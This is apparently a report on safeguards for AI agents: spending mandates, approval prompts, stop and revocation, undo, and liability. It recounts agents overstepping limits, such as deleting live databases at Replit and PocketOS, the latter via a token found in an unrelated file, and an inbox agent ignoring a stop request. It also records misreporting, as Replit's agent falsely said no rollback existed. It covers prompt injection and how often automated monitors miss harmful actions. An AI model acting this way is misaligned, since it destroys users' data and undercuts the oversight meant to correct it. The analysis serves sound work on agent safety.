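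Card networks can also enforce limits on their side of the payment. In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT users would be able to link their Visa cards and have agents shop for them. Fortune (2026) reports that the arrangement could reach any merchant that accepts Visa, whereas Visa's earlier attempts covered one retailer or a small group. OpenAI's own Instant Checkout had ended in March. It was prone to errors, and few merchants adopted it, because OpenAI charged a fee.

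OpenAI's agents browse, compare and buy, while Visa handles authorisation and watches for fraud. Visa describes tokens that replace the card data and work only for specific agents and uses. A copied token would be much less useful to a thief than a card number.

Users can cap spending, restrict the types of merchant and require their own approval before certain purchases, according to Quartz (2026). These controls are easier to understand than a list of product IDs, but less precise. Global News describes a demonstration in which a user asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150, and it finds and buys a pair on that instruction. A $150 cap at electronics shops would permit that purchase, but it would also permit a $149 keyboard. An AP2 Checkout Mandate listing particular headphones would not permit the keyboard.

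Fortune reports that Mastercard has been adding agent features on a smaller scale, including agents that buy services for a business. In one example, a coffee shop plans an advertising campaign for a launch and authorises an agent to buy what it needs from web and advertising suppliers. The shop would find it hard to list approved products in advance, so it would probably have to rely on a budget and a list of suppliers.

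### Know-your-agent checks

Banks must identify their customers before opening accounts for them, a duty known as "know your customer". *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists a similar check for agents, "Know Your Agent", among the controls that financial markets will need as agents start to pay for services and deal with each other. The person or institution behind the agent would remain the legal party to the transaction.

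Gong starts from what others in the market need to know about an agent's transaction: who authorised it, what mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent chose, whether that party delivered the service, and how someone could reconstruct events later. A mandate can show the first two. The rest require other evidence, especially when an agent relies on a data supplier, a wallet operator and perhaps another agent. A company would then have to know both whether the first agent had permission to start and whether each economically important step stayed within the mandate.

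These checks probably matter most where nobody has identified the payer. Gong notes that in regulated finance, somebody has to open an account and pass identity and money-laundering checks before an agent can act as a counterparty. On a public blockchain, software can already control a wallet and trade without either step.

AP2 instead tries to limit what any agent can do, trustworthy or not, and leaves merchants to decide whether to deal only with agents they recognise. Neither approach replaces the other. A know-your-agent check could keep out a provider with a record of fraud, but it wouldn't detect that a web page had hijacked a reputable provider's agent. A mandate would cap the damage from such a hijacking, though merchants couldn't use it to learn about the provider's past.

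### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves them with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

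The wallet is open only to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and have an eligible US card. They use it through OpenAI's "dots" agents. OpenAI designed the wallet to work with merchants' existing payment systems, so merchants don't have to sign baskets or check mandates as they would under AP2, but they do have to allow the agent onto their sites. Some websites block agents by accident, and fraud software can wrongly flag a legitimate agent and decline or cancel the order. OpenAI has published guidance for merchants and is working with fraud-screening firms, including Forter. Other companies block agents deliberately. Two days before the launch, United Airlines said that it would stop agents from booking tickets.

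OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that users would set limits on spending, categories or time periods. That would make the wallet similar to AP2's second mode.

| | ChatGPT Wallet at launch | AP2 with the user away |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The items, total and card | Limits on a future purchase |
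| Security check | Before every purchase | When the user approves the limits |
| Who approves the final basket | The user | The agent, within the limits |
| What the merchant needs | Its existing card system, open to agents | Software that signs baskets and checks mandates |
| Evidence | A record of each approval | Signed limits, basket, closed mandates and receipts |

With ChatGPT Wallet, a user buying a ticket for the parent who can't stand for long has a chance to notice the word "standing" just before paying. With AP2's second mode, the user has that chance only when approving the limits, perhaps weeks earlier and in a list of ticket types. But the wallet's user will probably miss tickets that go on sale at 3 a.m. and sell out in minutes. Frequent approvals may also become less useful if people stop reading what they approve.

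AP2 offers stronger evidence in principle, because several companies sign parts of it and each can check the others. The value of OpenAI's record in a dispute will depend on who holds it and whether a merchant or bank can verify it. These questions matter less while the user personally approves every basket. Once the wallet lets users set limits in advance, that record may be the main proof of what the user allowed, and the wording of the limits will also matter more. A $150 monthly limit on "tickets" would let the agent buy a seat at the wrong concert, while an AP2 mandate that lists the right tickets would not.

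## Can a person stop an agent in time?

An access token or a mandate limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still do unwanted things within those limits, so someone may have to stop it. If an agent is clearing out a user's mailbox, for example, the user can interrupt it in three ways. An approval prompt lets the user refuse before the agent deletes anything. A stop button pauses the task partway through. Revocation withdraws the agent's credentials, so the mail server rejects its requests even if the agent is still running.

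### Approval before an action

When the model proposes an action, the software around it checks the user's settings and then runs the action, blocks it or asks the user for approval. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and terminal command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A developer couldn't start a large job and walk away, because the agent would soon be waiting for an answer.

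Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a different default from August 14 for new sessions on several subscription plans. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version made this the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the software sorts actions:

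1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do specific commands that the user has chosen to always allow.
2. Edits inside the project folder go ahead, because the developer can review them later in the project's history.
3. Everything else goes to the automated check, including most terminal commands, web requests and the starting of other agents.

The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain injected text. If it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.

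Browser and office agents have mostly asked permission for fewer actions. OpenAI said when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 that the agent would ask before consequential actions such as purchases, and that users would have to watch it do certain tasks, such as sending email. ChatGPT Wallet still requires approval for every purchase. Automated review is also spreading beyond code. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

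### Pausing a task

A pause takes effect between steps. The software stops calling the model for the next action, and the user can correct the instruction or end the task. Claude Code lets users interrupt at any time, and OpenAI's 2025 agent also let them take over the browser. Claude Code pauses on its own and prompts the user after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. If it is running without a screen and there is no user to prompt, it ends the process.

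A stop button is more dependable than a typed request to stop, because a button that ends the agent's loop doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and carried on when told to stop.

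Stopping an agent in time also requires someone to be watching. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during a task, but 40% at least sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted, so a person often has little time to react. The longest 0.1% of these stretches, which few people will watch throughout, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

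### Why revocation lags

A user who gives up on the mailbox agent can go to the email provider's settings and remove its access. The authorisation server then cancels the refresh token, so the agent can't get new access tokens. But it already holds one, and a mail server that checks only the token itself will accept it until it expires. If the agent takes r actions a minute and the token has L minutes left, the number of further actions N is at most

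N = r × L

In the worst case, the user removes access just after the agent has renewed its token, when the token has 60 minutes left. At 10 actions a minute, up to 600 more actions can go through. If the user removes access at a random moment in the hour, the average would be 300, still enough to do a lot of damage to a mailbox.

Some actions can still run after the agent loses its token. An agent may have handed work, such as a scheduled email or an overnight deletion, to another system that runs it later. That system often uses its own credentials, so it doesn't need the agent's. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automated check caught the commands before they ran. Stopping an agent won't cancel a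 deletion that is already in a queue, so somebody has to find it and cancel it.

Agents that start other agents cause a similar problem. If each has its own token, revoking the first agent's access leaves the others working, unless the authorisation server tracks which agent started which. The user may not know the others exist. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that it was impossible to see what such helper agents were doing or what instructions they had. Anthropic runs its automated check when one agent hands work to another, because the first agent's instruction appears to the second as if it came from the user. The check can block the handoff, but when the results come back it can only attach a warning.

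Payments are harder to undo. If the agent has already submitted a card payment, revoking its permission blocks the next purchase but doesn't cancel the submitted one, and the user has to seek a refund or dispute the charge.

### Shorter tokens, central checks and budgets

Engineers can shrink the lag in several ways. The figures below assume the same agent, taking 10 actions a minute.

| Arrangement | Most actions after revocation | Main cost |
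|---|---|---|
| Token valid for 60 minutes | 600 | None beyond the lag |
| Token valid for 5 minutes | 50 | Frequent renewals |
| Central check, with answers reused for 30 seconds | 5 | Extra delay, and dependence on one system |
| Budget of 20 actions before renewed approval | 20 | Interruptions to legitimate work |

Before each action, the service can check with a central system that the agent still has authority. This would make revocation almost immediate, but it delays every action. Designers often let the service reuse a recent result, which brings back some of the lag in revocation. They also have to decide whether agents should keep working when the central system fails. If they do, nobody can stop them during the failure, but halting them means one fault can interrupt a whole company's work.

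An action budget stops an agent after a set number of actions, even if nobody has noticed a problem. A spending budget does the same for money. Any agents that the first one starts have to share its action count, as with Muruaga's running total for spending.

A limit on the total number of actions counts opening an email the same as deleting one, so it makes more sense to limit irreversible actions. These seem to be rare. Anthropic classed 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls as apparently irreversible. At that rate, 600 actions would include about five irreversible ones, and a limit of one or two would seldom interrupt ordinary work. The estimate is rough because a model classified the calls and saw each one in isolation. An agent that someone is trying to stop is also probably not behaving typically.

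### Do people read what they approve?

Approval seems the safest of the three interruptions because it is the only one that comes before any harm, but it depends on the judgment of the person giving it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. When the agent presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them, so they are evidently able to refuse.

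Many users avoid the permission prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that lets some terminal commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In an earlier Anthropic study, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

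The most direct test involved 1,053 paid testers on a coding job. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran this experiment to justify a product change, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. These limitations do less to explain the drop over a session, which also fits what practitioners report. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 21% said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

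In Yan's independent study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the actions that exceeded the request.

Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was about to act, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, since all the later recruits went into this one. Still, writing the rules doesn't seem to have made people stricter.

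Yan's results also support keeping approval. The people who had to approve each action blocked more of the assistant's overreach than either of the other groups. But they saw only 18 prompts, and a developer may see hundreds.

Uninformative approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as one that named a script without showing what it would do.

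### Fewer prompts or better ones

One response is to ask for a person's approval only when an action is risky. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this with simulated approvers who tired as prompts accumulated, and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter. The software therefore has to recognise risk correctly. Yan built a tool that uses a language model to sort other tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting. When a simulated user banned a category, the sorter failed to stop 14% of the tools in it.

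Sorting by risk also misses the problem described earlier, in which permitted actions add up to a forbidden one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks low-risk because the tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine.

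Hossain and colleagues tested a prompt that shows where the file came from, repeats the user's original restriction, and states the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 24% with the new one. The study had 80 participants, 20 for each of four designs. A plain list of the same facts in time order lowered approvals to 33%, so most of the improvement probably came from showing more information at all, and the remaining difference could be chance. The new prompt also took twice as long to answer, about 33 seconds instead of 16. That delay is reasonable a few times a day, but users won't accept it every 10 seconds.

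Automated screening takes the tired person out of the decision. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely control. The reviewer also misses dangerous actions. Simon Willison, a software developer who accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would still have gone through. In an earlier Anthropic test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the missed cases, it recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, it might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

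An independent test found much higher miss rates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents routine maintenance tasks. The agents' automated checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In one task, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved the deletion.

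These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 89% because the paid testers' commands were plainly dangerous, whereas Yang and colleagues mostly studied ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. In 132 of 143 cases, the rule the agent broke appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, so a careful person who didn't know the rule might have approved the action too. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, the checks missed only 8% to 26% of these actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Writing that sentence may be the easiest protection available, though it only helps users who know in advance which limits matter.

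The third reply is batching, which combines several steps into one decision, usually by asking the user to approve a plan. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them. But a plan can't cover what the agent learns later. In the invoice case, the plan would have included "send report to auditor", and the user would have approved it before the agent opened the supplier's file. Checkpoints during the task would help, and Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred them to a single confirmation at the end. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also warns about the "always allow" button, the crudest form of batching, which reduces the number of prompts by quietly widening what the agent may do.

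### What the law and companies demand

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system's output and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, a problem close to approval fatigue. The article sets no time limit for the halt. Reaching a safe state may be harder than stopping quickly, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database can leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished.

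Article 14 doesn't generally require approval of every action, and Anthropic argues that no rule should. It says such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells an agent that such a rule would slow down. Its experiment supports the argument when the task is a long coding session, but Yan's study gives it less support when the task is a short list of personal errands.

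Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

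The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that in October Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, urged companies to treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. This is a sounder principle than relying on the model's good behaviour, since training can fail. But it doesn't cover queued jobs or tokens that are still valid, so a company could satisfy it with a stop button that doesn't cancel the jobs or revoke the tokens.

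OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's own research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the system works. Each time a job requests more output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored answers to this check, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests.

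At 10 actions a minute, an agent can take about six more actions in 35 seconds. The decision to stop it can take far longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that OpenAI would halt a flagged process if staff couldn't show that the alert was false within 30 minutes, long enough for 300 actions at that rate. Monitoring software can now pause some jobs directly, depending on the risk. An earlier alert had not led to the expected stop, according to Olivier's *Après les dérapages de ses IA* (2026), so OpenAI had reason to tighten the procedure. Control Room also cuts off the model's output, so a command already sent to another computer may still run to the end.

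Customers can't use Control Room. It covers OpenAI's most advanced research jobs and is expanding to its other research. OpenAI told 凤凰网 that its public services run on a more centralised system with separate emergency procedures, but those are for OpenAI's staff. A ChatGPT user whose agent is emptying a mailbox can use the stop button or the email provider's settings page.

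## Which actions can be undone, and how?

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. If it deletes half a mailbox before the user stops it, someone still has to recover the messages. Sometimes a rollback can restore the earlier state exactly, as when a developer returns a file to yesterday's version. A purchase usually allows only a compensating action, such as a refund, which offsets the payment but still leaves the user to return the item. Once a stranger has read private information, nobody can undo the disclosure.

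| | Restore exactly | Compensate | Cannot recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A label the agent changed on an email | A grooming appointment the agent booked by phone | A web search that contained a private detail |
| Coding | A code change that nobody else has used | A rented server, which the company can cancel but must pay for until then | A customer list posted to a public project |
| Payments | An item in the basket | A shirt that the shop takes back | The buyer's home address, once the shop has it |

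*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The last condition fails easily. If an agent changes a price in an online shop from $40 to $4, the owner can correct it in seconds, but customers may already have ordered at $4.

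Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible, 39 hard to recover, 18 compensable and 31 restorable. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and most of the others moved towards "irreversible".

They disagree partly because the same action can be harmless in one place and destructive in another. An agent that closes a browser tab, for example, may destroy a half-written message. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from an editor that allows formatting.

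### Five ways to undo an action

**Version control** keeps every saved version of a project. Git, the system most programmers use, stores each version as a commit that points to the one before. If an agent commits a bad change, the developer can add a new commit that reverses it or move the project back to the commit before it. Moving back is risky once other people have added work. When Waghmare and Sufi tried going back one commit after a colleague had committed on top of the agent's change, the command removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place.

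**A snapshot** is a copy of a file, a database or a whole machine at one moment. The software takes it before the agent acts and later restores it by overwriting whatever is there, which can also destroy other people's work. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited one paragraph of a file and someone else then edited a different one. Restoring the snapshot erased the later edit every time. A three-way merge instead compared the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file, then removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

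**Staged changes** take effect only after the user approves them. The agent prepares its edits, the user reviews the differences, and the software applies or discards all the edits together. A database transaction similarly holds changes back until a command makes them permanent. Cancelling the transaction after that command doesn't undo the changes.

**An undo log** lists each action with whatever the software needs to reverse it, such as the old value of a setting. The software should write each entry before it acts, because a crash could otherwise leave a change with no entry. To undo the job, the software reverses the logged actions from last to first.

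**Compensating actions** extend the undo log to things nobody can restore, such as bookings. Database researchers described this pattern, called a saga, in 1987. According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system has a language model write a compensating action for each step when it plans a job, and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. Another system, STRATUS, gives a separate "undo agent" a running list of the actions to reverse.

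### A trip that fails at step three

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a visit to a client. The agent has four steps to complete:

1. It adds the trip to the user's private calendar.
2. It books a hotel for $200 and stores the booking number in the calendar entry.
3. It tries to buy a flight, but the last seat has gone and the airline refuses the order.
4. It would have emailed the client to confirm, but it never gets that far.

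The software now works backwards.

| Step | How the software undoes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Email | Nothing to undo | Nothing |
| 3. Flight | Checks that the airline took no money | Nothing |
| 2. Hotel | Cancels the booking and gets $180 back | A $20 fee, and the user's name and phone number in the hotel's records |
| 1. Calendar | Deletes the entry | Nothing |

The order in which the software undoes actions matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. For example, if it first deleted the calendar entry containing the hotel booking number, it would lose the number it needs to cancel the hotel.

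The order of the original steps matters too. The client never heard about the visit because the email came last. If the agent had sent it first, the user would have had to write an apology. An agent should therefore wait to take an irreversible step until everything it depends on has succeeded.

### GoEx

GoEx, an early attempt to build these ideas into software for agents, runs the actions that a language model proposes. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge what an agent has done than to check the code it is about to run. But someone who checks afterwards needs a way to reverse a bad result, or at least to limit the damage.

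For a web service such as Slack, GoEx searches a stored list for a matching reverse action. If it finds none, it prompts the language model to write one. It then records whether the reversal worked, so that the model should be wrong about each kind of action at most once. Because a single mistake could still do serious harm, developers can restrict GoEx to reversals they have checked themselves. Even a reversal as simple as deleting sent messages needs care, because the software needs the correct number of messages to delete.

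GoEx has two ways to undo a change to a database. It can make the change at once and keep ready a reverse command that it has tested on a small imitation of the database. Other people can carry on working, but the model may have written the reverse command badly. Or GoEx can hold the change in an open transaction until the user decides whether to keep it. The database then guarantees the undo, but work is slower. GoEx uses Git in the same way for files.

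Some actions cannot be undone, and Patil and colleagues give email as an example. For these actions, GoEx limits which accounts the agent can reach, an approach they call damage confinement. A request to send a Slack message unlocks the user's Slack credentials but not their bank credentials. The method is crude because GoEx only searches the request for the service's name, so even a request that forbids using a service could unlock its credentials.

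Patil and colleagues describe a design but don't measure how often its reversals succeed. They also accept that checking the result isn't always best. With an audit report, for example, it may be better to check the process.

### What later tests found

More recent systems use rollback to help an agent try again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working memory and its surroundings together, and keeps notes on the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool to request a return to an earlier state, along with a lesson about what went wrong. The request must include a reason and can't change anything by itself.

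Rewinding to an earlier state works well inside a sandbox, but it cannot reverse a payment to an outside company. If the software rewinds the agent's memory to a point before the payment, the agent may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to limit such repeats.

Double payments can also happen without any rollback. Suppose the airline in the example had sold the last seat to the user, but the connection dropped before the confirmation arrived. The agent would see an error, and if it tried again it might buy a second ticket. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested this kind of fault on 12 office tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. Across the 12 tasks they made 2,880 pairs of runs, and each pair repeated the same task once with the fault and once without. Without the fault,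 the agents succeeded in 2,406 runs, or 84%. The recovery rate counts only those runs:

recovery rate = runs that succeeded both ways ÷ runs that succeeded without the fault = 1,124 ÷ 2,406 = 47%

When the software simply retried after an error, 53% of runs produced a duplicate, such as a second charge. The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a reference number that the agent attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. At the three services that supported the key, every run recovered and none produced a duplicate. Most of the others ignored it, so the share of runs with duplicates across all 12 tasks fell only to 45%.

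The main results come from two small Llama models that are far weaker than current commercial models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between ordinary success and recovery in newer commercial models. Better services would probably help more than a better model, because even a careful agent needs some way to check with the airline whether it already has a ticket when a confirmation is lost.

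Waghmare and Sufi found little sign that better undo would reduce the number of approval prompts by letting agents take reversible actions without asking. In a replay of 1,209 harmless recorded runs, a guard based on their classes would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule requiring approval for any change. Backing up private files first would have removed one prompt. The guard caught more attacks, 29 out of 29 compared with 18, because it treated opening a web page after reading private data as a possible leak.

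### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build apps by describing them to a coding agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database while the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the platform, according to Fortune (2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

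The agent said it had "panicked", but that is weak evidence of the cause, for the reasons given earlier about models' accounts of themselves. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, gives a more useful explanation: the app's test and live versions shared one database, so the agent could destroy customer data while working on what looked like a draft.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent answered that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to posts reproduced by LatestLY. Replit's notice, as quoted by The Stack, had described rollbacks as covering database changes. Anyone in Lemkin's position should check the platform's documentation and ask its support staff before believing an agent that says the data is gone.

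Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Its agent now reads live data through a read-only copy.

Recovery still has limits that a user could easily miss. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that the agent saves checkpoints of the whole project, including the database, but a rollback restores the database only if the user ticks a box. Even then, the rollback restores only the test database, and the live one needs a separate procedure. Neon, which supplies databases for Replit apps, typically keeps their history for up to seven days, so someone who notices the damage after two weeks may be too late.

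### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, gave the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in a test environment. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the agent ran into a login problem, looked for a workaround and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the company's live database. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the company lost three months of customer data in nine seconds.

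The database was hosted by a company called Railway. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. The token had the widest access Railway offers, partly because Railway's setup process didn't make the narrower options obvious. Customers who deleted a database on Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours. But the agent used the API, the connection meant for other software, and deletions made that way were immediate. The command also made the backups look unavailable.

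Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, but later did, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

The delay would have helped an earlier customer, who lost a database on April 13. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told the customer that deletion through the API was permanent. The delay doesn't cover every way of losing data, however. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer had erased the contents of a database without deleting the storage that held it. The reply was that this case was very different from PocketOS, because Railway's safeguards protect the storage. An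 agent can make either mistake, so a company needs its own backups, kept where the agent's credentials don't work.

### Deadlines for getting money back

A buyer can try to reverse a payment in several ways, which have different deadlines. The deadlines below are typical, but the merchant, the card network or local law may set others.

| Route | Who can start it | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a hold (money the bank has reserved but the merchant hasn't collected) | The merchant; the hold also lapses by itself | Until the merchant collects, often within a week, or longer for hotels and car hire |
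| Cancellation | The buyer, or an agent with access to the account | Often until dispatch; 24 hours for many US flight bookings |
| Refund | The merchant, usually at the buyer's request | The shop's returns period; EU buyers have at least 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases |
| Chargeback | The buyer's bank, at the buyer's request | Often 120 days under card network rules; US law gives credit card holders 60 days from the statement to report a billing error |
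| Return of a stablecoin transfer | The recipient | None, because the sender can't force a return |

Acting quickly matters most just after an order is placed. If the user in the shirt case notices the order within the hour, the shop may be able to cancel it before taking payment. A week later the user has to return the shirt, and after the returns period a chargeback may be the only option left. Some purchases lack one of these options. For example, the EU's right to withdraw doesn't cover tickets for an event on a fixed date, so a buyer whose agent chose a standing ticket by mistake depends on the seller's goodwill.

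Stablecoins, company-issued digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, offer the least protection. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, the sender can only ask for the money back. Some issuers can freeze tokens, but that doesn't return them to the sender. Gong describes a system called x402 that already lets agents pay for data and online services in stablecoins. For these payments, a low spending limit is a better safeguard than any plan to recover the money.

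### Should users be able to void an agent's deals?

Chan and colleagues propose going further than these routes. Their agent infrastructure would include a standard way to void or undo an agent's actions when it malfunctions or someone hijacks it. For example, the operator of a messaging system could withdraw a malicious message before it spread to other agents. Two users could also let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

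Undoing an agent's deal can hurt the other party. If an agent orders an $80 birthday cake and its user voids the order the next day, the bakery may already have baked it. Chan and colleagues accept that merchants may resist because they can't predict demand if orders may be voided. They suggest that governments could intervene where the benefits outweigh the costs, as US law already does by letting cardholders dispute fraudulent charges.

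Easy reversal could also make people careless. Developers would have less reason to build good oversight, and users less reason to watch their agents, because whoever runs the rollback system would cover the losses. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollback like insurance. A user who has to pay the first $20 of every reversal has some reason to check what the agent is buying.

They leave deliberate abuse as an open question. For example, a user's agent might book a hotel for $200, and when the price drops to $150, the user might claim that the agent malfunctioned. The hotel can't verify this because the user's instruction is in the agent provider's systems. Signed mandates would help. An order outside the mandate would be void and an order within it would stand, so a user couldn't cancel a deal just because they regretted it. This rule would be hard on someone who had approved a mistaken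 draft of the mandate, but the hotel could check the order against what the user signed.

The case for voiding a deal is strongest in the first minutes or hours, before the seller has spent anything. Once a bakery has started baking a cake that an agent ordered, for example, voiding the order only moves the loss from the user to the bakery, and the question becomes who should be liable for it.

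## Who answers when an agent goes beyond its instructions?

When nobody can undo an agent's purchase, the user usually bears the loss under US law, at least as far as the shop and the bank are concerned. The user may then have a claim against the agent provider, but the law on that claim is much less settled.

### The agent as the user's tool

The agent can't bear the loss, because only people and organisations can own property, sign contracts or defend a lawsuit. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), an agent that controls a wallet may be able to move money, but US law can't hold it responsible when something goes wrong. A court therefore has to attribute the agent's actions to a person or organisation.

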